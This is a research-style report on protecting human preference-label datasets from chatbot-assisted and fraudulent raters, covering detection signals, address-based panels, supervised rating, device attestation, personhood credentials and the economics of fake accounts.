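Copying was a useful clue in the summarising experiment on Prolific, where Veselovsky and colleagues flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied text and only 9% of the rest. Xu and Malkin found at least one copy or paste in nearly 31% of the responses they analysed, so they treated copying as suspicious only when the person also pasted in text from elsewhere. Raters in a click-only task have nowhere to paste text, so researchers can observe only copying, which is the more ambiguous of the two signals.

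Leaving the page is weak evidence that a participant used a chatbot. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who had switched tabs at least as many times as the survey had open-ended questions. The results matched their other evidence of chatbot use for 79.9% of participants, but flagging nobody would have matched for 77%, because they suspected only 46 of 199 people. Mouse clicks were no use, averaging 72 for the suspected group and 69 for the rest.

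*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* recommends tracking window switches, particularly to find people who use a chatbot for part of a task. It also recommends logging attempts to copy text, even when the website blocks them. Both suggestions make sense for preference labels, because a rater who copies both answers and leaves the page before nearly every choice should be checked.

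Tracking copying and window changes doesn't detect a rater who consults a chatbot on a phone, because the website records only a pause before the click. Xu and Malkin point out that retyping a chatbot's written answer saves little time, which discourages people from doing it in surveys. A preference rater has nothing to retype and can enter the chatbot's verdict with one click.

They suggest screen recording only as a last resort, and admit that people could get around it. They also propose a locked-down browser like those some universities use for exams, which would block other programs on the same computer but wouldn't stop people from using a phone. Some people might accept being recorded for a five-minute survey, but raters who work for weeks would give up far more privacy, and the buyer still couldn't see their phones. Xu and Malkin told participants in advance that they would record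 typing, clicks, mouse movements and internet addresses, and any buyer who collects such records should also tell raters in advance.

### Scoring a dataset and accusing a person

A score that is too unreliable to judge one rater can still be informative about a thousand. In the example, if 20% of raters copy the chatbot, the average conditioned score falls from 0.080 to 0.051, because both raters in a pair have to be honest to share anything beyond the chatbot's answers:

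$$0.8^2 \times 0.08 \approx 0.051$$

Averaging over a few hundred raters reduces chance error enough for the buyer to detect this fall. If the 20% had clicked at random instead, the conditioned score would have fallen by the same amount, so the buyer also needs the ordinary score to distinguish the two. Random clicking would lower the ordinary score from 0.205 to 0.131, while copying would raise it to 0.231. A dataset with an unusually high ordinary score and an unusually low conditioned score is therefore more likely to contain copied labels than careless ones.

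To turn this into an estimate, the buyer needs to know what clean data would look like. The buyer could have supervised people label some of the same items, though these people would need to resemble the other raters. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the distribution of scores to assess a dataset's quality, but they don't test whether it can reveal the share of copied labels.

Accusing an individual rater requires much stronger evidence. Suppose the method separates honest raters from copiers as well as it did in the GPT-4 test (0.85), and both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that spares most honest raters would miss many copiers, while one that catches 80% of copiers would also flag about 27% of honest raters. If 50 of 1,000 raters are copiers, a buyer using the second cut-off would flag 40 copiers and about 250 honest raters.

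Buyers do act against individual workers. Among the researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had noticed AI-written answers, as many blocked workers as rejected submissions. Those researchers had text to examine, which buyers who collect only clicks do not have.

A worker whose submission is rejected can lose access to future tasks as well as the payment for that one. Xu and Malkin, like many researchers, admitted only people with an approval rate above 98%, so two rejections would exclude someone with 100 submissions. The worker may also have nowhere to appeal. *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to ethical research on language models, notes that crowdworkers have no guarantee of payment and lack the lawsuits and official complaints that ordinary employees in many countries can use. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) also describes researchers rejecting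 work for unclear reasons.

Platforms could limit the damage. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) recommends stricter limits on rejecting tasks and a mediation system for disputes. Xu and Malkin worry about the opposite problem, that Prolific's complicated rejection rules lead researchers to report too few cases. They want easier reporting and real consequences for offenders, along with safeguards against abuse. These aims are compatible if a report leads to an investigation rather than an automatic penalty.

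Buyers can protect their data without refusing payment. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the people they suspected. A buyer can do the same, give suspicious labels less weight, and invite low-scoring raters to a supervised session or a video interview before deciding whether to offer them more work. More labels from the same rater make the score less noisy, but an honest rater whose tastes match the chatbot's will still look suspicious.

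## Recruiting raters from home addresses

Address-based sampling controls who gets the chance to become a rater, while peer-prediction scores and screen records can only sort raters who have already joined. A research company draws homes at random from a list of addresses, then writes to or visits the people who live there. Pollsters developed the method, and nearly all the evidence for it concerns survey answers rather than preference labels.

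### From an address to an account

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, has recruited its American Trends Panel from home addresses since 2018. It starts with a Postal Service file of addresses that covers an estimated 90–98% of the population. It divides the file into groups, draws households at random from each, and mails them a letter with a payment that doesn't depend on joining. In each household it selects the adult with the next birthday, so that the keenest person doesn't automatically get the place.

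People who accept then wait to be invited to surveys. For a survey in June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) invited 60 members as a trial run, invited the rest of the online sample a day later, and sent two reminders over the next four days. Pew doesn't use routers, which are programs that let one person take many paid surveys in a sitting by passing the respondent straight from one to the next.

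Nobody can join such a panel by volunteering. If a company writes to 50,000 of about 130 million American homes, each home has roughly a 1 in 2,600 chance of getting a letter. Someone who controlled ten addresses would have about a 0.4% chance of getting even one. SSRS, a research company that runs such a panel, says each invitation has a unique link, so a recipient can't open several accounts or answer the same survey twice.

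SSRS also argues that few panel members will be fraudsters because few people in the population are. This assumes that fraudsters are no more eager than anyone else to accept a paid invitation. But even if one person in 1,000 were a fraudster, and every fraudster accepted while only one in five other people did, fraudsters would make up only about 0.5% of the panel.

Cheating on a panel also earns little. In Pew Research Center's May 2026 *Q&A* on AI and polling, Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's head of methods, describes a hypothetical fraudster with five AI accounts on opt-in sites. If each account took 200 one-dollar surveys a day, the fraudster would make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and receives an average of $11 for each, so they could usually make at most about $22 a month.

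SSRS, NORC and Ipsos all sell access to their panels, so they have a commercial interest in the method. NORC's panel is called AmeriSpeak. Ipsos's KnowledgePanel recruits by address and gives members without internet access a free device and a connection. SSRS also carries out surveys for Pew, so the two organizations' support for the method isn't independent.

### How opt-in samples compare

In June and July 2021, Pew Research Center (2023) gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 American adults, recruited from three probability panels and three opt-in sources. It compared their answers with benchmarks from high-quality government surveys and official records. Overall, the opt-in samples were about half as accurate as the probability panels.

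The gap was wider for some groups, according to another chapter, Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*. The opt-in samples had an average error of 11.2 percentage points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, which Pew describes as nearly twice the error for the general population. The probability panels' errors for the same two groups were about a third as large, at 3.6 to 3.8 points. For people aged 65 and over, the opt-in error was only 2.6 points.

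Many of the opt-in answers were implausible. According to government data, 0.1% of adults received at least three of four benefits (food stamps, Social Security, unemployment pay and workers' compensation) in the previous year. In the opt-in samples, 6–9% of respondents said they had, and the figure was 15–18% among those who said they were under 30. Pew suspects that many of these people were neither young nor Hispanic, and said yes to anything that might qualify them for a paid survey. The birth-year menu began with the most recent year, so claiming to be young also took less scrolling.

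Random recruitment greatly reduced false answers but didn't eliminate them. About 1% of the probability panels' members claimed at least three of the benefits, still roughly ten times the true rate. The study took place before ChatGPT existed, so it can't show whether random recruitment reduces chatbot use.

A developer who only wants an average preference may lose little by using an opt-in sample. NORC (2025) accepts that such samples often come close to the benchmarks nationally but is more critical of their results for subgroups. Good Authority, a political science site, describes an opt-in poll that appeared to show that many young Americans denied the Holocaust. When Pew asked its own panel the question, very few did. A dataset meant to compare the preferences of different age groups could contain similar errors, and there would be no official record to check it against.

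Some sellers of opt-in samples dispute how widely Pew's result applies. Enns, Goranson and colleagues, writing for Verasight, report that its panel, with fewer respondents and simpler weighting, was more accurate than the opt-in samples Pew tested. Verasight recruited some of its panel through address sampling, so the comparison doesn't show that an all-volunteer panel would do as well.

### An address typed into a form

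Asking volunteers for their addresses is no substitute for choosing addresses first and recruiting raters from them. The best evidence comes from Mercer (2026), *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, which used an opt-in survey of 11,114 people that Pew ran in November 2024 to test three ways of removing people who make no effort to answer truthfully.

The first was a set of trap questions whose true answer is almost certainly no, such as whether the respondent used Fizzypress, an invented social media site, or had visited the International Space Station. The second was CloudResearch's commercial screening tool. For the third, Pew asked people for their name and home address, then looked for a match in a national file of registered voters. About half agreed, and Pew found a match for 73% of those who did.

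| Screening method | Share of people removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Average bias towards options shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points |
| CloudResearch's tool | 48% | 2% | 4 points |
| Match to the voter file | 64% | 12% | 9 points |

Address matching made the data worse because it removed mostly careful people. Only 3% of those who refused to give their details said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched a record, though they may have used somebody else's. A buyer told that a panel has verified its raters' addresses should therefore ask whether the company chose the addresses or the raters supplied them.

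Mercer also found that bogus respondents did not answer at random. People who gave irrelevant or nonsensical written answers favoured Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 29 points, and the order of the candidates did not explain the gap. In an earlier study, people who said yes to almost everything claimed to have voted for Joe Biden in 2020 by margins of 34 to 51 points. Mercer thinks many such respondents name the winner. Careless raters may take a similar shortcut, such as picking the longer of two answers.

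Removing bogus respondents made the survey's estimate of the 2024 vote less accurate. The survey showed a tie before screening and a three-point Harris lead after screening with trap questions, but Trump won by about two points. The bogus respondents had hidden the genuine ones' lean towards Harris. A buyer who removes dishonest raters from a set of preference labels may similarly uncover a bias among the honest raters that the dishonest ones had been cancelling out.

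### Checking a crowd against a random sample

A buyer who can't afford a full random sample can still use a small one to check opt-in respondents. SSRS gave the same survey to its own panel and to an opt-in sample, then trained an algorithm called an isolation forest on the panel's answers alone. The algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random and gives low scores to unusual combinations of answers, which take only a few splits to separate from the rest. SSRS flagged the opt-in respondents whose scores were lower than those of 99% of its panel.

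Nearly 9% of the opt-in respondents failed at least two of six quality checks, compared with 1% or fewer of the panel members. About 7% claimed to receive workers' compensation, Social Security and food stamps, a combination that almost nobody receives. Removing the flagged respondents cut that share to about 3%. The algorithm worked much worse when SSRS trained it on the opt-in sample, because false answers don't look unusual in a sample that contains many of them.

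Two of the six checks set their cut-off at the most extreme 1% of the panel, so the panel was certain to do well on those. The method is also poor at detecting chatbots, because their answers tend to form plausible combinations.

A random sample could help in another way with copied preference labels. If its members answer honestly, they supply the human preference rate, which a buyer of contaminated labels doesn't know. The buyer can then estimate the chatbot's share of the other labels from the observed rate $q$:

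$$c = \frac{q - p_{\text{human}}}{p_{\text{machine}} - p_{\text{human}}}$$

In the earlier example, crowd raters choose the diplomatic answer 52% of the time. If the random sample chooses it 45% of the time and the chatbot 80%, the chatbot's estimated share of the crowd labels is (52 − 45) / (80 − 45), or 20%. With 4,000 independent labels from each source, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the buyer could confirm a share of 20% but couldn't detect one of 1%. The estimate is also valid only if crowd raters have the same tastes as the random sample. Weighting both groups to match the population would remove only some of the difference in tastes.

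No AI developer or researcher appears to have published preference labels from a probability panel, or a comparison of such labels with crowdsourced ones on the same pairs. The belief that these panels would supply cleaner preference labels is so far an inference from surveys. In a keynote to panel researchers, Buskirk (2026) proposed that probability panels could play an important part in AI development.

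### Members who ask a chatbot

Kennedy accepts that Pew's members could use AI to answer its questions. Her point about earnings explains why nobody would run a fraud business on the panel, but it doesn't apply to a member who uses AI to finish sooner. Address-based sampling does almost nothing to prevent that. *Who Answered This Survey?*, from the newsletter New Instruments, distinguishes fake respondents from real ones who hand their answers to an AI agent, and suggests that survey researchers know more about fighting the first problem than the second.

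Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT helped with 1% of submissions on Prolific, but the rate on a probability panel could be higher or lower. Panel members take few surveys, so they have less reason to develop a routine for getting through them. But assistance on Prolific was more common in better-paid tasks, and Pew pays an average of $11, several times the $1.50 typical in Westwood's calculations.

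No published study appears to have measured chatbot use inside a probability panel. In *Survey data contamination through Large Language Models*, presented at a February 2026 conference on household panels, Höhne, Claassen and colleagues (2026) said the extent of the problem in surveys was unclear. They trained a classifier to separate answers by Google's Gemini from survey answers from 1,512 people recruited through Facebook, and it caught 97–100% of Gemini's answers. They labelled the Facebook answers "unclear" rather than human because some respondents might have used a chatbot too. They are also considering making predictions from closed questions, which would be more useful for preference labels.

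*Detecting AI Generated Survey Responses* (Huang) describes a detector that NORC built for chatbot-written answers. Its training examples of human writing came from AmeriSpeak members. They were a sensible choice, but if any of them used a chatbot, the detector would have been trained to classify chatbot text as human. It is therefore a poor tool for measuring AI use on AmeriSpeak itself.

As a rough comparison, about 1% of the written answers in Pew's 2024 opt-in survey were probably AI-generated, though Mercer warns that these had an obvious style and that subtler ones may have been missed. A probability panel could get a better figure by inviting its members to donate their chatbot histories, as the Prolific study did.

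### Fabricated interviews

When a company sends interviewers to people's homes, the buyer also has to trust the interviewers. An interviewer can skip a visit and fill in the answers, and a supervisor can invent whole households. Experienced interviewers know what real answers look like, so their inventions can be hard to spot. Researchers also struggle to measure the damage, because nobody has the genuine answers the interviewer should have collected. Most research on the subject relies on samples with few known fakes.

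Language models make it easier for a dishonest interviewer to invent written answers that differ from one household to the next. An interviewer who only has to record clicks can fake them without a language model. Konstantin Bogatyrev is due to give a talk at the London School of Economics in November 2026, *Detecting AI-generated responses in outsourced survey data collection* (LSE, 2026), but he does not appear to have published any results yet.

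The buyer can contact some households to ask whether anyone visited. Suppose one of 20 interviewers invents every visit and all 20 report the same number of visits. Calling 20 households at random would miss that interviewer's work about 36% of the time. Calling one household for each interviewer takes the same number of calls and always includes an invented visit. A fraudulent interviewer might supply a friend's phone number, so the buyer should draw the addresses and find the contact details independently of the interviewers.

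Panels that recruit by post and collect answers online depend less on interviewers, but the company running the panel could still invent members. Op4G's managers did this with their own opt-in panel. A list of randomly drawn addresses would not have stopped them unless someone outside the company had checked it.

### People who never join

A random draw doesn't produce a random set of members, because most people decline the invitation. The German Internet Panel sent interviewers to recruit members in 2012 and 2014, and about half of the people they approached took part in the first interview. According to the University of Mannheim's *German Internet Panel Response Rates*, 18.5% of the 2012 sample and 21.0% of the 2014 sample registered for the panel. The completion rate for the 2012 group fell from 92.5% in the first online survey to 69.7% in the sixth, ten months later.

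AmeriSpeak's response rates look much worse, at 3.3% for a survey in June 2025 and 2.3% for one that December (American Statistical Association, 2026). But 1,163 of the 7,260 panel members sampled in June answered, which is 16%, so the 3.3% must also count people who never joined the panel.

A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who take part have different preferences from those who don't. Suppose that 20% of those invited join, and that 45% of them prefer a diplomatic answer to a blunt one, while 55% of everyone else does. The true figure is then 53%, but the panel's figure is 45%, so the less popular answer appears to win. A chatbot could cause the same error. Weighting corrects the error only if the difference in preferences is explained by characteristics that the company knows about, such as age or education.

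Pew's benchmarking is somewhat reassuring, because its probability panels were fairly accurate even though many people had declined to join. But the panels overrepresented people active in politics and civic life, who may also have unusual tastes in chatbot answers, particularly on political questions.

Members can also start to rate differently the longer they stay. Someone who has compared hundreds of chatbot answers may notice padding that a newcomer would accept, or may develop a quick rule for choosing. A buyer could check for this by giving the same comparisons to new and long-standing members. If the two groups disagreed, the buyer would have to decide whether the product was meant for experienced users or new ones.

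### How many labels a panel could supply

Suppose a company has 10,000 members, asks each to make 20 comparisons a month, and gets a response from 40% of them:

$$10{,}000 \times 20 \times 0.4 = 80{,}000 \text{ labels a month}$$

The response rate could be much higher or lower than 40%. *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026) reports that 5,119 of the 5,854 members Pew sampled (87%) completed a survey in February 2026. At that rate the company would get about 175,000 labels a month, compared with 32,000 at AmeriSpeak's 16%.

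| Dataset | Approximate size | Time needed at 80,000 labels a month |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data from Zhang, Pang and colleagues' peer-prediction tests | 42,000 labels | About two weeks |
| PRISM, opening prompts only | Up to 48,000 pairs | Under three weeks |
| Anthropic's 2022 comparisons | 160,000 labels | Two months |
| Votes in the Arena vote-rigging study | 1.7 million votes | 21 months |
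| Skywork AI's final training set | 26 million pairs | 27 years |

A panel could therefore match the datasets that academics use and the one Anthropic collected on MTurk, but it couldn't replace the largest collections, where language models made many of the labels. It could also supply a test set, which needs far fewer labels than a training set. With 1,600 independent raters, for example, the margin of error on the share who prefer one model to another is about 2.5 percentage points.

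If the company paid $11 for a batch of 20 comparisons, the average Pew pays for a survey, the 4,000 people who responded would receive $44,000 a month, or 55 cents per label. The company would also have to approach roughly 46,500 people to recruit 10,000 members if about one in five joined, as in Germany. Kennedy attributes the cost of Pew's surveys to this kind of work, including posting letters and letting people answer by telephone.

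The company could get more labels by giving each member more work, but this would weaken one of the panel's main protections, which is that members have little reason to automate their work. Members still couldn't open a second account, but at 200 comparisons a month and the same rate of pay, each would earn $110 instead of $11 and have ten times as much tedious work to hand to a chatbot.

Specialists are even harder to recruit this way. If one adult in 500 belongs to a profession, a panel of 10,000 will include about 20 of its members. At a 40% response rate, eight would take part and produce 160 labels a month. A developer who wants doctors to compare medical answers, or programmers to compare code, would do better to recruit them through employers or professional bodies. Raters for languages other than English and Spanish are also hard to recruit, since Pew's February survey was available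 only in those two.

### Rating under supervision

In a stricter form of in-home recruitment, an interviewer stays in the room while the person rates. The interviewer brings a tablet that shows only the comparisons and asks the rater to put their phone away. Because the interviewer can see the rater's hands, this is one of the few arrangements that can stop someone from consulting a chatbot on a second device.

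Home visits are also slow. If a visit produces 40 comparisons and an interviewer completes four visits a day, 80,000 labels take 500 days of interviewers' time, not counting homes where nobody answers the door. Many people may also refuse, since almost nobody in Verasight's survey chose an interviewer at home. Supervised sessions at a library or office would reduce staff travel but exclude people who can't easily get there.

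An interviewer's presence could also change what people choose. Baseler and Chen (2026), in *Familiar Faces, Honest Answers?*, tested this with small business owners in Uganda. They randomly assigned each owner an interviewer they had met before or a new one, and an interview in person or by phone. Neither factor had much effect on average answers, the spread of answers or how many people dropped out. The main exception was for socially desirable answers, which make the respondent look good.

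Choosing between AI responses may be more sensitive than answering questions about a business. Someone who enjoys a rude joke might choose the polite answer if a stranger is watching. The interviewer can reduce this pressure by sitting where they can see the rater but not the screen, and by having the tablet send the choices directly to the buyer. The buyer would still need to contact some households afterwards to check that the interviewer didn't make the choices without the rater.

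These costs matter less if the buyer uses supervision only to check a cheaper source. A hundred visits would take 25 interviewer-days and produce 4,000 labels, the same number as in the earlier estimate of a chatbot's share. The margin of error would be wider than six points, because 40 labels from one person give less information about a population than 40 labels from different people. Making 400 shorter visits, with ten comparisons each, would narrow the margin but require more travel.

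## Tying each rater to a device or a verified identity

Tying each account to something hard to get in bulk, such as a phone, a passport or an eye scan, is a cheaper way to keep out false accounts than sending interviewers. It does much less to stop a genuine rater from asking a chatbot which answer to pick.

### What each tie proves

| Tie | What it shows | Who can still get through |
|---|---|---|
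| Validated phone number | Someone could read a text message sent to that number | Anyone who buys or rents numbers in bulk |
| Device fingerprint | The site has probably seen this browser or phone before, or probably hasn't | Anyone who changes browser settings or switches device |
| Attestation | A genuine copy of the app is running on a genuine device | Anyone who controls several devices |
| Identity document with a live face check | The person at the check resembled the photo on an apparently genuine document | An owner who then hands over the account |
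| Personhood credential | The holder has a credential that the issuer gives each person only once | An owner who lets someone else use it |

The buyer validates a phone number by texting it a code, which the rater types in. One person can have many numbers, so this check alone is a weak limit. A device fingerprint combines details such as screen size, language and browser version into a rough signature. It takes no effort from the rater, but two people with the same model of phone can look identical, and one person can look like two by changing browsers.

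In a live face check, the rater photographs an identity document and then films their face, often while turning their head. Software compares the face with the photo on the document and looks for signs of a mask or a recording. Repeating the check at random times would force people who rent out their accounts to stay available, though they could pass each check and then hand the account back to the renter.

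In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a way for people to prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design such a system, describes an issuer that gives the credential to a user, who presents it to online services. The user can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

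The best-known example is World ID, whose issuer scans people's irises to check that they haven't already enrolled. (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the company behind it.) Enrolling twice is harder than it would be if the issuer counted phones, because someone with ten phones still has only one pair of irises. World ID also suits raters who would rather not attach their names to opinions about politics or religion. But raters can lend the credential to someone else, or use it themselves and copy a chatbot's choices.

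### How attestation works

Apple's attestation service is called App Attest. A labelling app first asks the phone to create a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The private key can sign messages and never leaves a protected part of the phone's hardware. The public key can check those signatures but can't produce them. The remaining steps, according to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* and a talk for developers, Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), are roughly these:

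1. The buyer's server sends the app a random value, called a challenge, which it will accept only once.
2. The phone sends Apple the challenge with data about its hardware and the new key. Apple checks the data and returns a signed attestation.
3. The buyer's server verifies Apple's signature, the challenge and the app's identity, then stores the public key with the rater's account.
4. When the rater submits a label, the server sends a new challenge, and the phone signs the challenge and the label together with its private key.
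5. The server checks this signature, and also checks that a counter on the phone has gone up since the last submission.

The challenge and the counter prevent someone from resending a recorded submission, and the signature prevents them from changing an A to a B on the way to the server. Apple gives the example of a quiz app that a fraudster has altered to submit false answers. Someone could alter a labelling app in the same way, to send thousands of choices without displaying any comparisons. App Attest is designed to let the server reject those choices.

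According to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, Google's Play Integrity service for Android reports whether the app is unmodified, whether the device is certified, and whether the user installed or paid for the app on Google Play. The Android Developers Blog (2025) describes a stronger verdict that also depends on security updates on phones with Android 13 or later. According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, the hardware check extends to televisions. A buyer could therefore, in principle, use a television as the rater's device.

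Apple warns that a phone with compromised security may still pass attestation and then obtain valid attestations for altered copies of the app on other devices. Apple therefore tells developers roughly how many keys each device has attested for their app in the past 30 days. An ordinary phone needs only a key or two, so one that obtains attestations for 200 altered copies should stand out. The count would not expose a room of 200 separate phones, because each phone's count would look normal.

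A high count is only a reason to investigate, because reinstalling the app or restoring the phone from a backup also creates a new key. Apple therefore advises developers not to block people for a high count or reject new keys outright. A fraudster could exploit this by deleting the app each month and registering again under another name. A buyer who wants one rater per phone needs an additional way to recognise the phone.

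Even when the check works as intended, the signature shows only that a genuine copy of the app sent the rating, not that a person tapped the button, let alone read both answers.

### When a false identity pays

Suppose someone spends $K$ on a false identity, for example by buying another phone. They earn $w$ for each task and pay $c$ for an AI agent to complete it. After $N$ tasks, they make a profit if

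$$N(w - c) > K$$

With Westwood's figures of $1.50 in pay and 5 cents in running costs per task, it takes 69 tasks to recover the cost of a $100 identity, or more than 17 months at four tasks a month. Without the $100 cost, the first task would be profitable.

The account also has to survive that long. If the platform has a probability $d$ of catching and banning it after each task, the account lasts $1/d$ tasks on average, so the identity is worth buying only if

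$$d < \frac{w - c}{K}$$

In this example, the threshold is 1.45%. A check that caught one in 50 false tasks would end the average account after $72.50 of profit, which is less than the cost of the phone. Even mediocre detection is therefore useful when identities are expensive. Where new accounts are free, the fraudster would lose almost nothing to the same check because they could replace the account immediately.

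These calculations assume that the identity works on only one platform. If the same phone can join ten panels that each offer four tasks a month, the fraudster recovers $100 in under two months. They can also sell the phone afterwards, so it costs them only its depreciation. Better-paid work recovers the money faster too, and specialist labelling at $20 a batch would cover the phone after six batches.

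Renting an account avoids the initial cost. In the trade that AlgorithmWatch investigated, some workers split their pay with the account's owner. If they split it evenly, a renter who uses an agent keeps 70 cents of a $1.50 payment after paying for the agent, starting with the first task.

A genuine rater who asks a chatbot for answers already owns the phone and is the person on the passport, so the price of a second identity won't deter them. They mainly gain time. If a $1.50 task takes ten minutes by hand and one minute with a chatbot, their earnings rise from $9 to about $87 per hour of work. A limit on tasks stops them from filling the saved nine minutes with more paid work, but they still save the time. The risk of losing a good account might deter them.

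### Limits on how much each person can do

The formula also shows why some panel companies limit how many surveys each member can take. Verasight's *A Simple, but Crucial, Strategy for Keeping Bots and AI Fraud out* (2026) argues that fraudsters will avoid panels with a low limit and go where they can take one survey after another. But it acknowledges that recruiting members is expensive, which gives even companies that originally drew their members at random a reason to use each one as often as possible.

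Verasight recommends asking a supplier for the maximum number of surveys a member can take in a week. A supplier that sends people straight from one survey to the next may count the whole chain as one survey, so the buyer should also ask how it counts chains. Verasight says it has limited how often its own members can take surveys since it was founded, but it does not state the limit.

The survey company 1Q limits members' access to surveys and allows only one member per validated phone. In the trade magazine Quirk's (2025), it says it sends each survey to selected members, who can't choose from a list of surveys or ask for more. Members answer through an app or by text message. 1Q, which sells the panel, claims that this made it "100% bot-free". The method gives fraudsters less to gain, but it doesn't establish that no program has ever answered a text message.

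Low limits on how many sessions each rater can do cause problems for preference labelling. A rater who does four sessions a month, with 20 comparisons in each, produces 80 labels a month. At that rate, it would take more than two months to collect 180 labels from one person, the average per rater in the data that Zhang and colleagues used to test peer prediction. The limit makes false accounts less profitable, but the buyer also has to wait longer for enough labels to notice a genuine rater copying a chatbot. Raters also get less practice, which they need for long projects with detailed instructions.

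### Labels collected through app advertisements

Rapidata, a company in Zurich, has already collected preference labels through people's phones. It buys advertising space in apps and fills it with short tasks. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (2024), by Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, who both work at Rapidata, describes how the company used this method to rank four image generators. The company showed people two images and asked which they preferred, which looked more plausible, or which better matched a caption. Each comparison received 26 votes. Within a few days, the company had more than 2 million votes from 144,292 people in 145 countries.

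That averages about 15 votes per person. Up to three preference comparisons took 12.5 seconds in total, so a typical participant probably spent only a minute or two on the whole study. Few people would open a chatbot to save about four seconds on a comparison. Some people may have voted much more than average, but the design doesn't require anyone to do hundreds of similar tasks, which is when delegating becomes tempting.

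The same approach would be much harder with text. People can compare two pictures of a giraffe at a glance, but comparing two long answers about a medical problem takes several minutes, and someone who has just been interrupted by an advert may not want to read them.

Rapidata's quality checks are designed to catch careless people. Some comparisons have an obvious answer, and anyone who responds too quickly has to wait five seconds. A program that can interpret images could answer the obvious comparisons correctly and respond slowly enough to avoid the delay. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen did not compare contamination in the votes they collected with contamination in labels from another source. They call the participants representative of the world population, although Africa was overrepresented, Asia and North America were underrepresented, and participants reported their own age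 and gender.

Rapidata ties votes to devices more loosely than attestation would. According to its *Privacy Policy* (2022), the company may receive a user ID, IP address, browser details and location from its advertising partners, and it uses this data to send similar tasks to people who have done well. It doesn't intentionally collect names. The policy doesn't mention attestation, though the company could use it without saying so there. Rapidata can recognise a returning device by its user ID only while the ID stays the same.

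In February 2026, Rapidata (2026) announced $8.5 million in new funding. The company claimed that its tasks reach tens of millions of people a day and that it builds "trust and expertise profiles" of respondents over time. However, a competent bot would also earn trust by giving good answers.

Users reached through advertisements may not be human. AppsFlyer's *Social Media on iOS hit 275% Real Users Lift* reports that three in four installs of social media apps on Apple devices were fake in the second quarter of 2025. AppsFlyer sells tools for measuring advertising, and the figure covers only one app category in one quarter. Fake installs also differ from fake votes because advertisers pay for installs. But Rapidata buys from the same broad market, so it needs to check that the taps it receives come from humans.

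*GameLabel-10K* (2024) describes a smaller project in which players of a mobile strategy game, Armchair Commander, chose between two images instead of watching adverts. In some pairs, one image came from a completely different prompt, so the right choice was clear. Players who did badly on these pairs went back to the adverts permanently. The researchers also tried allowing ties, but some players picked "tie" by default, even when one image was clearly better. These findings are useful for understanding inattentive people, but they don't show how many choices came from a machine.

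No published trial appears to have tested whether tying raters to devices makes preference labels less contaminated. A direct trial would randomly assign similar raters to ordinary accounts or attested devices, give both groups the same comparisons, and measure false accounts and chatbot use separately. Until then, the case for tying recruitment to devices rests on analogy with app security and with other research that relies on devices in people's homes.

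### What a television meter knows

Television researchers have used such devices the longest. A smart television can identify the programme on its screen, and a set-top box can record the channel, but neither can tell who is watching. In TV Tech's *Who's Really Watching?* (2026), Smriti Sharma of the measurement company Comscore gives the example of a television left on for three hours, which may have had one young viewer, a family of four, or no viewers because the owner was making dinner.

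Nielsen, the best-known American audience-measurement company, combines device data with a panel of viewers. The data, from 75 million devices in more than 45 million households, shows what was on. The panel, made up of more than 100,000 people whose ages and other details Nielsen knows, helps it estimate who was in front of the screen.

It is hard to tell who is present, even within the panel. A system that asks people to log in when they start watching will miss anyone who forgets. Some of Nielsen's panel members now wear a smartwatch-like device that picks up the programme's sound, so they don't need to log in, according to TV Tech's *Nielsen Details Improvements to Audience Measurement Capabilities* (2026). In a pilot covering seven major broadcasts, counting the additional people watching together raised the measured audience by an average of 4.19%, so if the new count is correct, the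 old one missed about one viewer in 25.

The wristband is a sensible way for Nielsen to check whether someone was there. A buyer of preference labels has the harder task of checking whether the rater made the judgement themselves. A wristband that picked up a sound from the labelling app would show that the rater was near the phone, but they could still be passing on a chatbot's verdict.

An internet address does not reliably identify a household. OpenAP, an advertising company, found that when the leading identity services had the same internet address on file, they linked it to the same postal address only about 10% of the time. A labelling company that claims to have verified raters' homes by their internet connections should explain how it dealt with this problem.

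Nielsen uses a known panel to correct a much larger set of device data. That method might still be worth copying, for example by checking labels collected through phones against labels from a small random sample of households.

### Telly's free televisions

A company could also give raters the device. Telly, an American start-up, gives households a 55-inch television with a second screen below the main one for adverts, news and games. In return, the household answers questions about itself and lets Telly use its data. According to Marketing Brew's *Telly falls short of delivering half a million TVs* (2024), the questions cover subjects such as cars, phone companies and insurance providers. Telly collects these answers for advertising, so its experience tests the hardware rather than preference labelling.

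In CBS News' *Give up your personal data and get a free 55-inch TV*, Telly's chief executive says that more than 100,000 people signed up for the televisions in the first 36 hours. Delivering them was much harder. Telly had promised to ship 500,000 sets in 2023, but Roettgers' *Telly had only 35,000 TVs in people’s homes last fall* cites a leaked investor update from November 2025 that put the number in homes at 35,000, up from 28,000 a quarter earlier. At that rate, reaching 500,000 would take about 16 more years, though Telly also planned to order 100,000 more sets. Techdirt's *Telly’s Plan For ‘Free’ Ad-Based TV Revolution Runs Into Quality Control Problems* attributes part of the trouble to poor shipping, which left many customers with broken televisions.

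A labelling company wouldn't need half a million sets. If 40% of 35,000 households each made 20 comparisons a month, they would produce 280,000 labels. A panel of 10,000 members would produce 80,000 if 40% of them also made 20 comparisons each.

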